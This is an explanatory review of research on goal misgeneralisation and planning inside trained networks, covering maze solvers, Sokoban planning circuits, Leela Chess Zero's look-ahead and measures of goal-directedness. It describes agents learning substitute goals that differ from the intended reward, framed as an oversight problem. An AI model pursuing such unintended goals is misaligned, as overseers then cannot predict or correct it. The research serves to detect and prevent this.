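The network still tended to move toward the top-right corner, where the cheese lay in training. The edits worked best for target squares near the route from the starting point to that corner, and less well for squares farther from it. When the replaced activations put the cheese far from the corner, the network could fail to go to it, as sometimes happens with real cheese. The 11 channels therefore account for only one of the goals the network seems to pursue.

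Mini and colleagues also found a pattern of activations that made the network more likely to head for the corner when they added it. Subtracting the pattern did not make the network less likely to go there, so reversing the edit that strengthens this goal would not have removed it. The cheese pattern had the opposite asymmetry. Subtracting it made the network pursue the cheese less, but adding more of it had no effect.

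### Wrong goal or wrong belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. But the channels hold a location, so one could equally say that the edits left the goal unchanged and gave the network a false belief about where the cheese was. Their finding that subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as keeping the network from seeing the cheese supports this reading. In the rat experiments, this would be closer to hiding the food than to making it repellent.

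The same doubt applies to the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues note that such an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. An agent that pursued coins but expected them always to be at the far right would run past a coin in the middle of a level, just like an agent with a goal of moving right. An overseer would want to know which kind of agent it was, because better perception might correct the first but would not change the second one's goal.

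Arghal and colleagues tried to separate beliefs from goals by comparing a system's actions with its own internal map. They again used a language model in grid mazes, but the method needs only activations and moves. They trained a probe to use the model's activations and a square's coordinates to classify that square as the goal, a wall, open floor or the model's own position. Applying the probe to every square produces a map. They then worked out the best moves on that map and checked whether the model made them.

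The decoded maps were imprecise, with the best probe classifying about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position, but it often missed walls. Averaged across grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded one. That share was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like ones. An observer who saw only the moves would have counted all of these mistakes as evidence that the model was not pursuing the goal.

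There are reasons to be cautious about the 57.9 per cent figure. Some mistakes would look optimal on a wrong map by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. The errors in the map may also come from the probe rather than the model. Across all moves, the real grid explained the model's behaviour slightly better than the decoded map did, with about 87 per cent of moves optimal on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to choosing a single most likely position for the goal and for the model. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

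They also had less success than Mini and colleagues in showing that the model uses the information. Its moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once; replacing those in a single layer had no effect.

An engineer could combine the two methods on the maze solver by taking the runs in which it went to the corner and reading from the 11 channels where the network represented the cheese. If the channels showed the cheese in its true position, a false belief about its location would be a poor explanation for those runs. If they showed it in the corner or nowhere, the network might have been pursuing cheese.

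### Predicting which goal training will produce

An overseer who could predict which substitute goals a network is likely to learn would know what to test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve learned a single target, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned a second target after the first. Brown and Young then tested every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, which included a colour and two shapes that were new to the agent.

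Training had not determined how an agent should choose between two such objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that a larger gap between two scores makes the choice more predictable. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. For 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they never had to choose between during training.

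These agents generally relied more on shape than colour, whereas Langosco's agent had favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. Both teams used the same training algorithm and convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. An overseer therefore cannot assume that agents will always favour the same kind of feature.

Goals from early training also persisted. An agent that had first learned to find one object continued to value that object's features after training on another, even if the two had no features in common. If the objects shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. An auditor who knew only the last training objective would miss these effects.

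Brown and Young also built a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It represents the preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them if each step pushed them towards higher reward. They report that its predictions are accurate, even for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it. So far they have tested it only on coloured shapes in mazes, where they could list the relevant features beforehand. For a fusion controller, someone would first have to identify those features.

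### Training that separates the goals

Designers can also try to train a system so that pursuing a substitute for the intended goal lowers its score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a training level "distinguishing" if pursuing the substitute goal in it can lead to worse results on the intended one. Suppose the best possible score is 1 and cheese lies away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the perfect policy, so it may well produce this one instead.

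Their alternative uses regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score on the same level. A second part of the training program, the adversary, selects the levels where regret is highest. Against a policy that ignores the cheese, it would select mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the policy may lose the whole point instead of a hundredth of one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the best possible against an ideal adversary is also close to the best possible on any mixture of the available levels, so pursuing the wrong goal cannot lower its score on the right one by much.

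The researchers compared regret-based training with ordinary training in three grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and in the third it needed about 1 per cent. In the world with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal at 1 per cent. The most flexible method produced the right goal in all three worlds with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000, but only when the researchers supplied the exact best score for every level. When it had to estimate those scores from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests, because high scores were rare there and the adversary had little evidence for choosing the right levels.

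A more direct approach is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains policies as decision trees, which are series of if-then tests, and applies them in a case study on detecting goal misgeneralisation. If a small tree never checks where the cheese is, an overseer can see that without running it. Tree-based models have so far had trouble with complex inputs, such as the images the maze solver receives.

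Regret-based training needs a reward function that is correct in the rare situations where the goals lead to different behaviour, and a simulator that allows the adversary to find or create those situations. In the same study, the most flexible method could succeed even when none of the initial levels distinguished the goals, provided its random edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

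## How was planning found inside a network built without a planner?

An overseer who knows which goal a network has learned may still not know how the network pursues it. The network might plan, by comparing the predicted consequences of possible actions, or it might follow a large set of learned rules that usually achieve the same goal. Observing its behaviour is often not enough to tell which, as Akam and colleagues showed with four fixed rules that reproduce the choices of a model-based learner. One of the most detailed attempts to find out by examining a network's internals concerns a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

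### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can push a box by walking into it but can't pull one. If a box ends up in a corner that isn't a target, the player can't get behind it to push it out, and the level can't be solved. A less obvious mistake is to push the nearest box onto the nearest target when that target is at the entrance to a corridor. This earns an immediate reward but may stop the player from reaching another box inside the corridor.

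A program randomly generates the levels used in this research, each with a playing area of 8 × 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The main training set has 900,000 levels, and researchers test networks on levels outside it, so memorised solutions are little help.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on these levels without any built-in planning machinery. Other game programs, such as DeepMind's MuZero, use a model of the game and a search procedure written by engineers, but this network has neither. It is a recurrent network that runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Its activations carry over between ticks and between moves, and they form grids that match the layout of the level. Training was model-free. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point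 for each box pushed onto a target, and it lost 1 point for each box pushed off a target and a small amount for every step.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set. Its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent when levels had seven boxes instead of four. In the test most suggestive of planning, Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing on the same image. This improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A planner could use the extra time to look further ahead, but a fixed table of responses would not benefit from it.

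Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by effects like these. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Other researchers wanted to know the mechanism, because something other than planning might produce the same effects in these particular games.

### Three conditions and two concepts

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own network of this design for 250 million steps and looked for plans in its activations. They say a system plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Unlike earlier definitions in reinforcement learning, theirs doesn't require the system to predict consequences with an explicit model of the environment.

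Bush and colleagues guessed that a network planning in Sokoban would store its plan square by square, using two concepts: the side from which the player will next enter a square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each concept has the value up, down, left, right or never. These values depend on what the network goes on to do, so the picture of the level does not contain them. The researchers therefore had to let the network finish each level before they could label its earlier positions.

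Bush and colleagues then trained probes to read the concepts from the activations. The smallest probe takes only the 32 activations at one square in one layer as input. It has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five values, which is far too few to work out a route through a Sokoban level. Some of its success might come from clues in the picture, such as a nearby wall, so they also trained baseline probes on the picture. The probes trained on the activations did far better.

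Extending a probe's input to the surrounding 3 × 3 squares improved the baseline considerably but made little difference to the probes on the activations. The network therefore seems to store information about each square at the matching position in its own grids.

### Watching a plan grow

Applying the probe to every square produces a map of arrows, and repeating this after each tick shows how the map changes. Bush and colleagues saw chains of arrows grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met, often several chains at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. The network had learned a different method from most planning programs in reinforcement learning, which engineers build to search only forwards.

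The arrows also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating plans. In one level, they first led a box down a corridor to a target, a route that would have cut the player off from another box and target. Within a few ticks, they switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, two chains of arrows led different boxes to the same target until one chain switched to a free target. These examples were selected from levels designed to make plans easy to see, and Bush and colleagues call this part of their evidence qualitative.

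A more systematic test used levels with a tempting target at the mouth of a corridor. If the network has to extend its plan back along the corridor before it can detect the trap, longer corridors should require more computing time. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no extra computing steps when the corridor was two squares long, one when it was four, two when it was ten and three when it was fourteen. A rule that recognised the trap immediately would not obviously take longer for a longer corridor.

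### Making the network take the long way

To test whether the plans influence the moves, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which the player could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers then edited its activations by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route at every step. They also added the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the player or the box had set off. They counted the edit as a success only if the network solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar size.

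| Layer edited | Player's path: probe patterns | Player's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns are a less reliable baseline than these averages suggest. Their success rates for the player's path had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points in every layer, so some of them must have worked quite often. The clearest contrast is in the bottom row, for boxes.

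Bush and colleagues also tried leaving out the "never" patterns, which might merely act as walls and force a detour. Success fell sharply for the player's path but much less for the box's route. In the examples they show, the decoded plan had switched to the long way after four steps, including on squares they had not edited.

The researchers also saved copies of the network during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies began to benefit reliably from extra computing time only once the probes could read both concepts well. This is a correlation, but it links the stored plans to the behaviour that first made people suspect planning.

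### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues independently found plans in another network of the same design. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on hard standard levels instead of purpose-built ones, and the results were weaker. When they edited the activations to send a box in a different direction, the network pushed it that way in 49.3 per cent of cases. The rate was low partly because many of those pushes would have made the level unsolvable, and the network tended not to make them. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end, which raised the rate to 82.5 per cent. If they stopped editing partway through, the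 network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps, and suspected that the cycles give the network time to finish its plan. Consistent with this, the network's plans were less accurate when a cycle began than at the same point in other levels, and they improved faster during cycles than at other times.

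Two experiments supported this explanation. Holding the player still for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. In the second experiment, the researchers held the player still just before a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the player then took the same path it had originally taken after the cycle, for at least 30 steps.

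### The circuits that build the plan

A probe can locate a plan without explaining how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced that process through the weights. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the network will push a box there to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so the network can store one push for a square in the near term and a different one for later.

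To check these labels, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels carried over from one step to the next, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

The plan begins when the network's first layers raise the values in path channels at squares next to boxes and targets. Small groups of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, then copy a high value from one square to the next along the channel's direction. Some kernels do this forwards and some backwards. The kernels that carry the plan round corners are weaker, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.

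Walls produce negative values. The same kernels spread these back along the chain and erase its last few steps, so another branch can grow. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested this account by editing the network. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network's plan went straight through the wall. When they cut the connections that let two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

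These kernels amount to part of a world model, because they encode which square a box will reach if the player pushes it in a given direction. Nobody had trained the network to predict this. An automated search also found similar channels and kernels in four other networks that started training from different random weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels and do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. The network's activations are also laid out like the board it plays on, which gave them an advantage that an overseer of the DIII-D fusion controller would lack.

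Researchers have disagreed about whether the network searches as well as plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this, because they had not found two plans present at once or a value attached to each. Bush and colleagues thought the changing arrows suggested an evaluative search. The circuits partly support this view, because two routes can be active together and the stronger one wins. But a route's strength is not a forecast of the reward it will earn, so whether this counts as evaluation depends partly on how strictly one defines the word.

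### A preference that differs from the reward

Training deducted 0.1 points per step, so shorter routes scored higher. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent route length. The network normally takes the shorter route because plans grow a few squares at a time, and a shorter plan connects the box to the target sooner.

They confirmed this in a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13. When they started the network with both plans drawn to within two squares of the target, it chose the longer route. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network therefore favours the plan closer to completion, which in ordinary play is usually also the shortest.

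Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. They regard the strength of a path as a kind of learned value and consider its mismatch with the reward harmless. One can doubt the label and still accept the experiment, in which two criteria that normally lead to the same result led to different ones. The researchers knew which situation would separate the criteria only because they understood the mechanism.

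### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

These findings concern one design and mostly one game. *General agents contain world models* proves a result about any sufficiently capable system, regardless of its design or training. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the probabilities of moving between states under each action never change and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state, takes a goal as input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.

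The agent must also meet a regret bound. For every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve, where δ is the maximum failure rate. If the best policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

An observer can then extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can press an unreliable switch, and the observer wants to know how often the switch works. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve either by stepping left and then having at most six of its next ten presses work, or by stepping right and then having more than six work. A capable robot will step in the direction that is more likely to achieve the goal.

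If the switch works 70 per cent of the time, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so the robot steps right. The chance of more than seven is 0.38, so the robot steps left when the observer raises the threshold to seven. The threshold at which it changes direction shows that the switch works about seven times in ten. The observer can recover the whole model by repeating this for other states and actions.

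If p is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals with up to 501 subgoals, the error is at most 0.033. If δ is 0.9, the agent may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, but the error is still at most 0.10. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have an accurate model even if it often fails.

The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A second proof shows that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. For longer goals, the method also worked on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the models extracted from them still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle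 longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state. The failure rate must be below one half for these agents, because otherwise an agent could meet the bound by tossing a coin between the two options, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences, are enough for agents that do not randomise.

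In the extension to hidden states, goals refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, even an optimal agent would not need to know how the environment works.

Neither version covers the Sokoban network, because some pushes leave the player unable to return to earlier states. The method would also be difficult to apply to a fusion controller. The EAST controller takes target values as inputs, but an engineer can't enter an either-or goal.

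### Knowing the route but not the destination

The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The model also doesn't reveal the agent's goals, since two agents with opposite goals could have the same model of their environment. *General agents contain world models* points out that one can use an accurate model to find good actions for any well-defined objective.

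The plans in the Sokoban network are more informative, because they show which square each box is heading for in the current level. But they do not show what the network would pursue in a different kind of level. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, targets appear as red squares. A network that learned to push boxes onto anything red could form the same plans, with the same circuits, as one that learned to push them onto whatever earns the reward. Telling these goals apart would require training or testing the network in levels where red squares and rewarded squares differ, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun.

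Taufeeque and colleagues hope their work will help others identify a network's goal and correct it if it is wrong. Planning makes this more urgent, because a planner with the wrong goal could find new ways to reach it in situations where fixed habits would fail.

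## Does finding look-ahead inside a network settle how it will act?

Reading a network's plan does not always let an overseer predict what the network will do. Editing the Sokoban network's plans usually changed its moves. The network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero also uses information about future moves, but research shows that in thousands of positions it arrives at the winning move partway through its computation and then plays a different one.

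Leela combines a neural network with a search program that engineers wrote. The network's move output gives a probability for each legal move, and its value output gives the probabilities that the player to move will win, draw or lose. The search uses both to explore possible continuations. In each position it reaches, it follows the move with the highest

average value + c × move probability × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

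Here c sets how much the search explores. The search visits a move more often if the network rates it as probable or if it leads to good positions, and the program then plays the most visited move.

In training, the move output learns to match the share of visits each move received in a search, and the value output learns to predict the game's result. The network in most of the studies below learned from searches that an earlier Leela network guided.

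To study the network alone, researchers switch off the search and take the most probable move after a single pass. The network still plays well, with a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. Any look-ahead then has to happen within its 15 layers. The network is a transformer, like most language models, but its activations are organized by board square, with 768 for each of the 64 squares.

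### Signs of future moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not. They counted each turn by either player as one move, so the "third move" is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply.

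For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched one square at a time, replacing its activations with those from the altered board, much as Mini and colleagues did with the maze solver's channels. Patching most squares made little difference, but patching the square where the third move would land had a much larger effect, equivalent on average to cutting the winning move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The choice of first move therefore depended on information stored at the square where the player's next move would land.

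Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads, which calculate how strongly each square draws on every other. One head often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the winning move's probability by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections had much less effect. A probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

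These tests followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended them to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low but better than on an untrained network. In puzzles with an alternative line of play, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it evaluates both lines. Cruz also found that the mechanism varies with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move lands on a different square. If all three moves land on different squares, no single head matters much.

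The forum post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues that the network may only have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. The network found the first move in slightly more than half of 1,895 composed chess problems, each with one winning move. But for the forced checkmates it solved, its value output gave a winning probability of only about 40 per cent, however long the checkmate took. A player who had calculated a forced checkmate would be almost certain of winning.

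Jenner replied that the problems may be so hard that the network sometimes picks the right first move because that move looks natural. For his own puzzle set, he excluded puzzles that a weaker network could solve, to make such luck less likely. He also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

### Solved midway, wrong at the end

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a move from every layer of the same network by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the move output. The moves generally got better with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the middle ones were rated around 1,000, the second-to-last layer 1,670 and the complete network 2,268.

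In some puzzles, however, the winning move was the network's top choice at an earlier layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". In one, Black can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 88 per cent two layers before the end, 31 per cent one layer before and 6 per cent in the final output. It retreated the queen instead, which loses.

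With filters like Jenner's, they collected 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the correct earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore finish the winning line if someone else started it. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice. In 68.3 per cent, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check.

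Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles to check the obvious explanation, that look-ahead had failed. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and so did zeroing the single attention connection. Probes predicted that square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could use for patching.

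It is less certain that look-ahead produced the midway solutions. The queen sacrifice was already the most probable move after the first layer, at 46 per cent. It is a capture that gives check, and the early layers favour captures, so the network may have found it there without looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues tested 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the winning move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the attention connection removed the winning move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they zeroed the rest of the head. Zeroing a similar connection in a second head too raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are minimum estimates, because the information can take other routes. They show that look-ahead matters to many midway solutions, but the winning move stayed first without either connection in more than half of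 these puzzles.

### Steering against safe play

To find out what overrode the winning moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kind of position each layer's moves lead to. They used scores from Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose authors wrote explicit formulas for qualities such as the safety of the king. For each layer, they calculated

preference for a quality = Σ (probability of move × change in score after move)

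The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then tested whether this shift caused the wrong moves. They used positions from ordinary games to find the change in activations that would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They applied the opposite change at the second-to-last layer, a technique called steering. The steered network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. Steering in random directions helped much less.

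This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering recovers solutions the network had already found, because the steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before steering. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a more aggressive network will do better on them even when there is no earlier solution to recover. Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements the preference.

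### What the training would have asked for

The move output was trained to match the results of a search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every forgotten puzzle to test whether it also favoured the safe moves. On average, it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the winning move, and in 99.4 per cent of puzzles that move got the most visits. Training would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had come up. They probably never did, and the network seems to have applied a bias towards safe moves, which works in ordinary games, to positions where it fails.

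The complete program, with its search switched on, usually corrects the error. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which it plays the winning first move. The last column gives that share when the search takes its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer instead.

| Search budget (positions) | Using the final layer | Using the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no look-ahead by search) | 0.0% | 43.7% |
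| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The final layer makes the search slower to find these moves, but removing it would be a mistake. Without search, the second-to-last layer gets only 76.7 per cent of the solved puzzles right, and its general play is much weaker.

An auditor who watched only the network's moves might conclude that it could not find these sacrifices, although a search of eight positions is enough to find more than half of them. Relying on the look-ahead instead would lead an auditor to expect sacrifices that the network does not play.

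### Which part expresses the goal?

The value output seems to agree with the look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues compared its ratings of the position after the winning move and the position after the move the network chose. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it rated the player's winning chances higher after the winning move.

But when the network misses a winning move, it has not already rated the position as won. In the puzzle position, before either move, the value output gave an average winning probability of 21.6 per cent and a losing probability of 36.3 per cent. In the queen sacrifice example, it gave Black a 96 per cent chance of losing before the sacrifice and a 99.8 per cent chance of winning after it. The disagreement appears only when someone plays the moves and runs the network on the resulting positions.

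One could therefore blame a false belief, arguing that the network wants to win but underestimates the sacrifice. The value output cannot confirm this, because its forecast depends on how the network is likely to play. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the winning probabilities after every legal move, weighting each by the probability that the network would play that move. The result was 23.0 per cent, close to the 21.6 per cent that the value output gave directly. The forecast may therefore be low partly because the network is unlikely to play the winning move.

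An overseer still has to decide what the network is trying to do. The most natural answer is that it is trying to win. Caution usually helps a player win, and the late layers that add it also make the network much stronger. On this view, forgetting a puzzle's solution would be a lapse of skill, like a careful player misjudging a sacrifice. The value output supports this answer only weakly, because a forecast of who will win would be just as useful to a program that was trying to lose, and the move output does not use the forecast during a single pass. The search does use it, and chooses moves partly because they lead to high values. The case that the complete program aims to win is therefore stronger than the case that the network alone does.

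Another answer is that the network aims to imitate the search, since that is what training rewarded. An overseer cannot use the forgotten puzzles to tell this goal from winning, because the search would nearly always have played the winning move too. The overseer would need positions in which the search goes wrong. Only 49 of the forgotten puzzles met that condition, and since the search relied on the same network, the search and the network are likely to share mistakes. A search guided by a different network might provide a cleaner test.

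The network may also have no single goal. The maze solver seemed to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and Leela's look-ahead and caution may likewise be separate tendencies, with the stronger one deciding the move. The steering result is consistent with this, because weakening the caution often led the network to play the sacrifice. It is equally consistent with a single goal of winning, if caution is a rule of thumb that the network has learned to rely on too heavily. As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, distinguishing these explanations would require a situation where they predict different moves. For example, researchers could look for positions where the network accurately forecasts the results of both a safe move and a risky one, and the risky one clearly wins more often. If the network still chose the safe move, its caution would look more like a separate goal.

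On present evidence, the goal of winning combined with excessive caution explains the network's behaviour at least as well as the alternatives, and it requires only one goal. But knowing that goal alone would give an overseer little help in predicting a particular move, because the move also depends on how cautious the network is. In the forgotten puzzles, the degree of caution decides the outcome.

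### Beyond one chess network

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they checked, including smaller ones. They ran the steering and look-ahead tests on only one network, so the cause of the forgetting may differ in the others.

A case from a newer Leela network points to a similar cause. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activations into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When they suppressed a feature that detects a White pawn on a square near White's king, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6 per cent. The pawn has no part in the checkmate,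 and they conclude that the network was giving too much weight to defence.

Researchers also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent, so the network seems to work on rival moves largely in parallel. This may help explain how one part of a network could favour a winning move while another favours its rival.

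All these networks play chess and come from the same project. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), the first version of Sandmann's study, contrasts the late changes in Leela's choice of move with the smoother convergence that researchers typically find in language models. The revised version, however, cites language models in which late layers override a correct answer, for instance when the prompt contains false examples.

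Applying the method to industrial controllers would be harder. The small DIII-D fusion controller has only one layer of activations, so it produces no series of provisional answers to read. A larger controller might produce such a series, but engineers would still need an independent way to tell which command was right. Chess researchers have Stockfish and puzzles with known solutions, whereas fusion engineers would have to rely on a simulator.

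## Is goal-directedness a fact about the system or about the observer's model?

After years of experiments on Leela's network, researchers can still describe it as pursuing one goal too cautiously or as having two goals that compete. Some philosophers and computer scientists think facts about the system alone cannot settle such questions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Their main target is MEG, which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices, so readers can check their examples by calculating the score.

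### Mice, stones and black holes

If a mouse's grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that random wandering then looks the same as perfect pursuit of cheese, so any system would count as having goals it cannot influence under the definition. But they concede in a note that MEG is zero for every policy in this grid. They add that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, which is true only because none of them provides any evidence of the goal.

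The score does have a different weakness, because it depends on whether the observer treats the empty grid as the whole environment or as one case among many. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid also scores zero, although most people would say it was looking for cheese. Its score would be positive if the observer also included grids where searching sometimes finds cheese.

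A stone that can't move has only one available action, so its highest possible MEG score is ln 1, which is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle the stone, so they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem covers only outcomes with no causal link to the decision, and it is debatable whether that applies here. The calculation still gives zero because every policy has the same utility, so the goal doesn't help predict the mouse's behavior.

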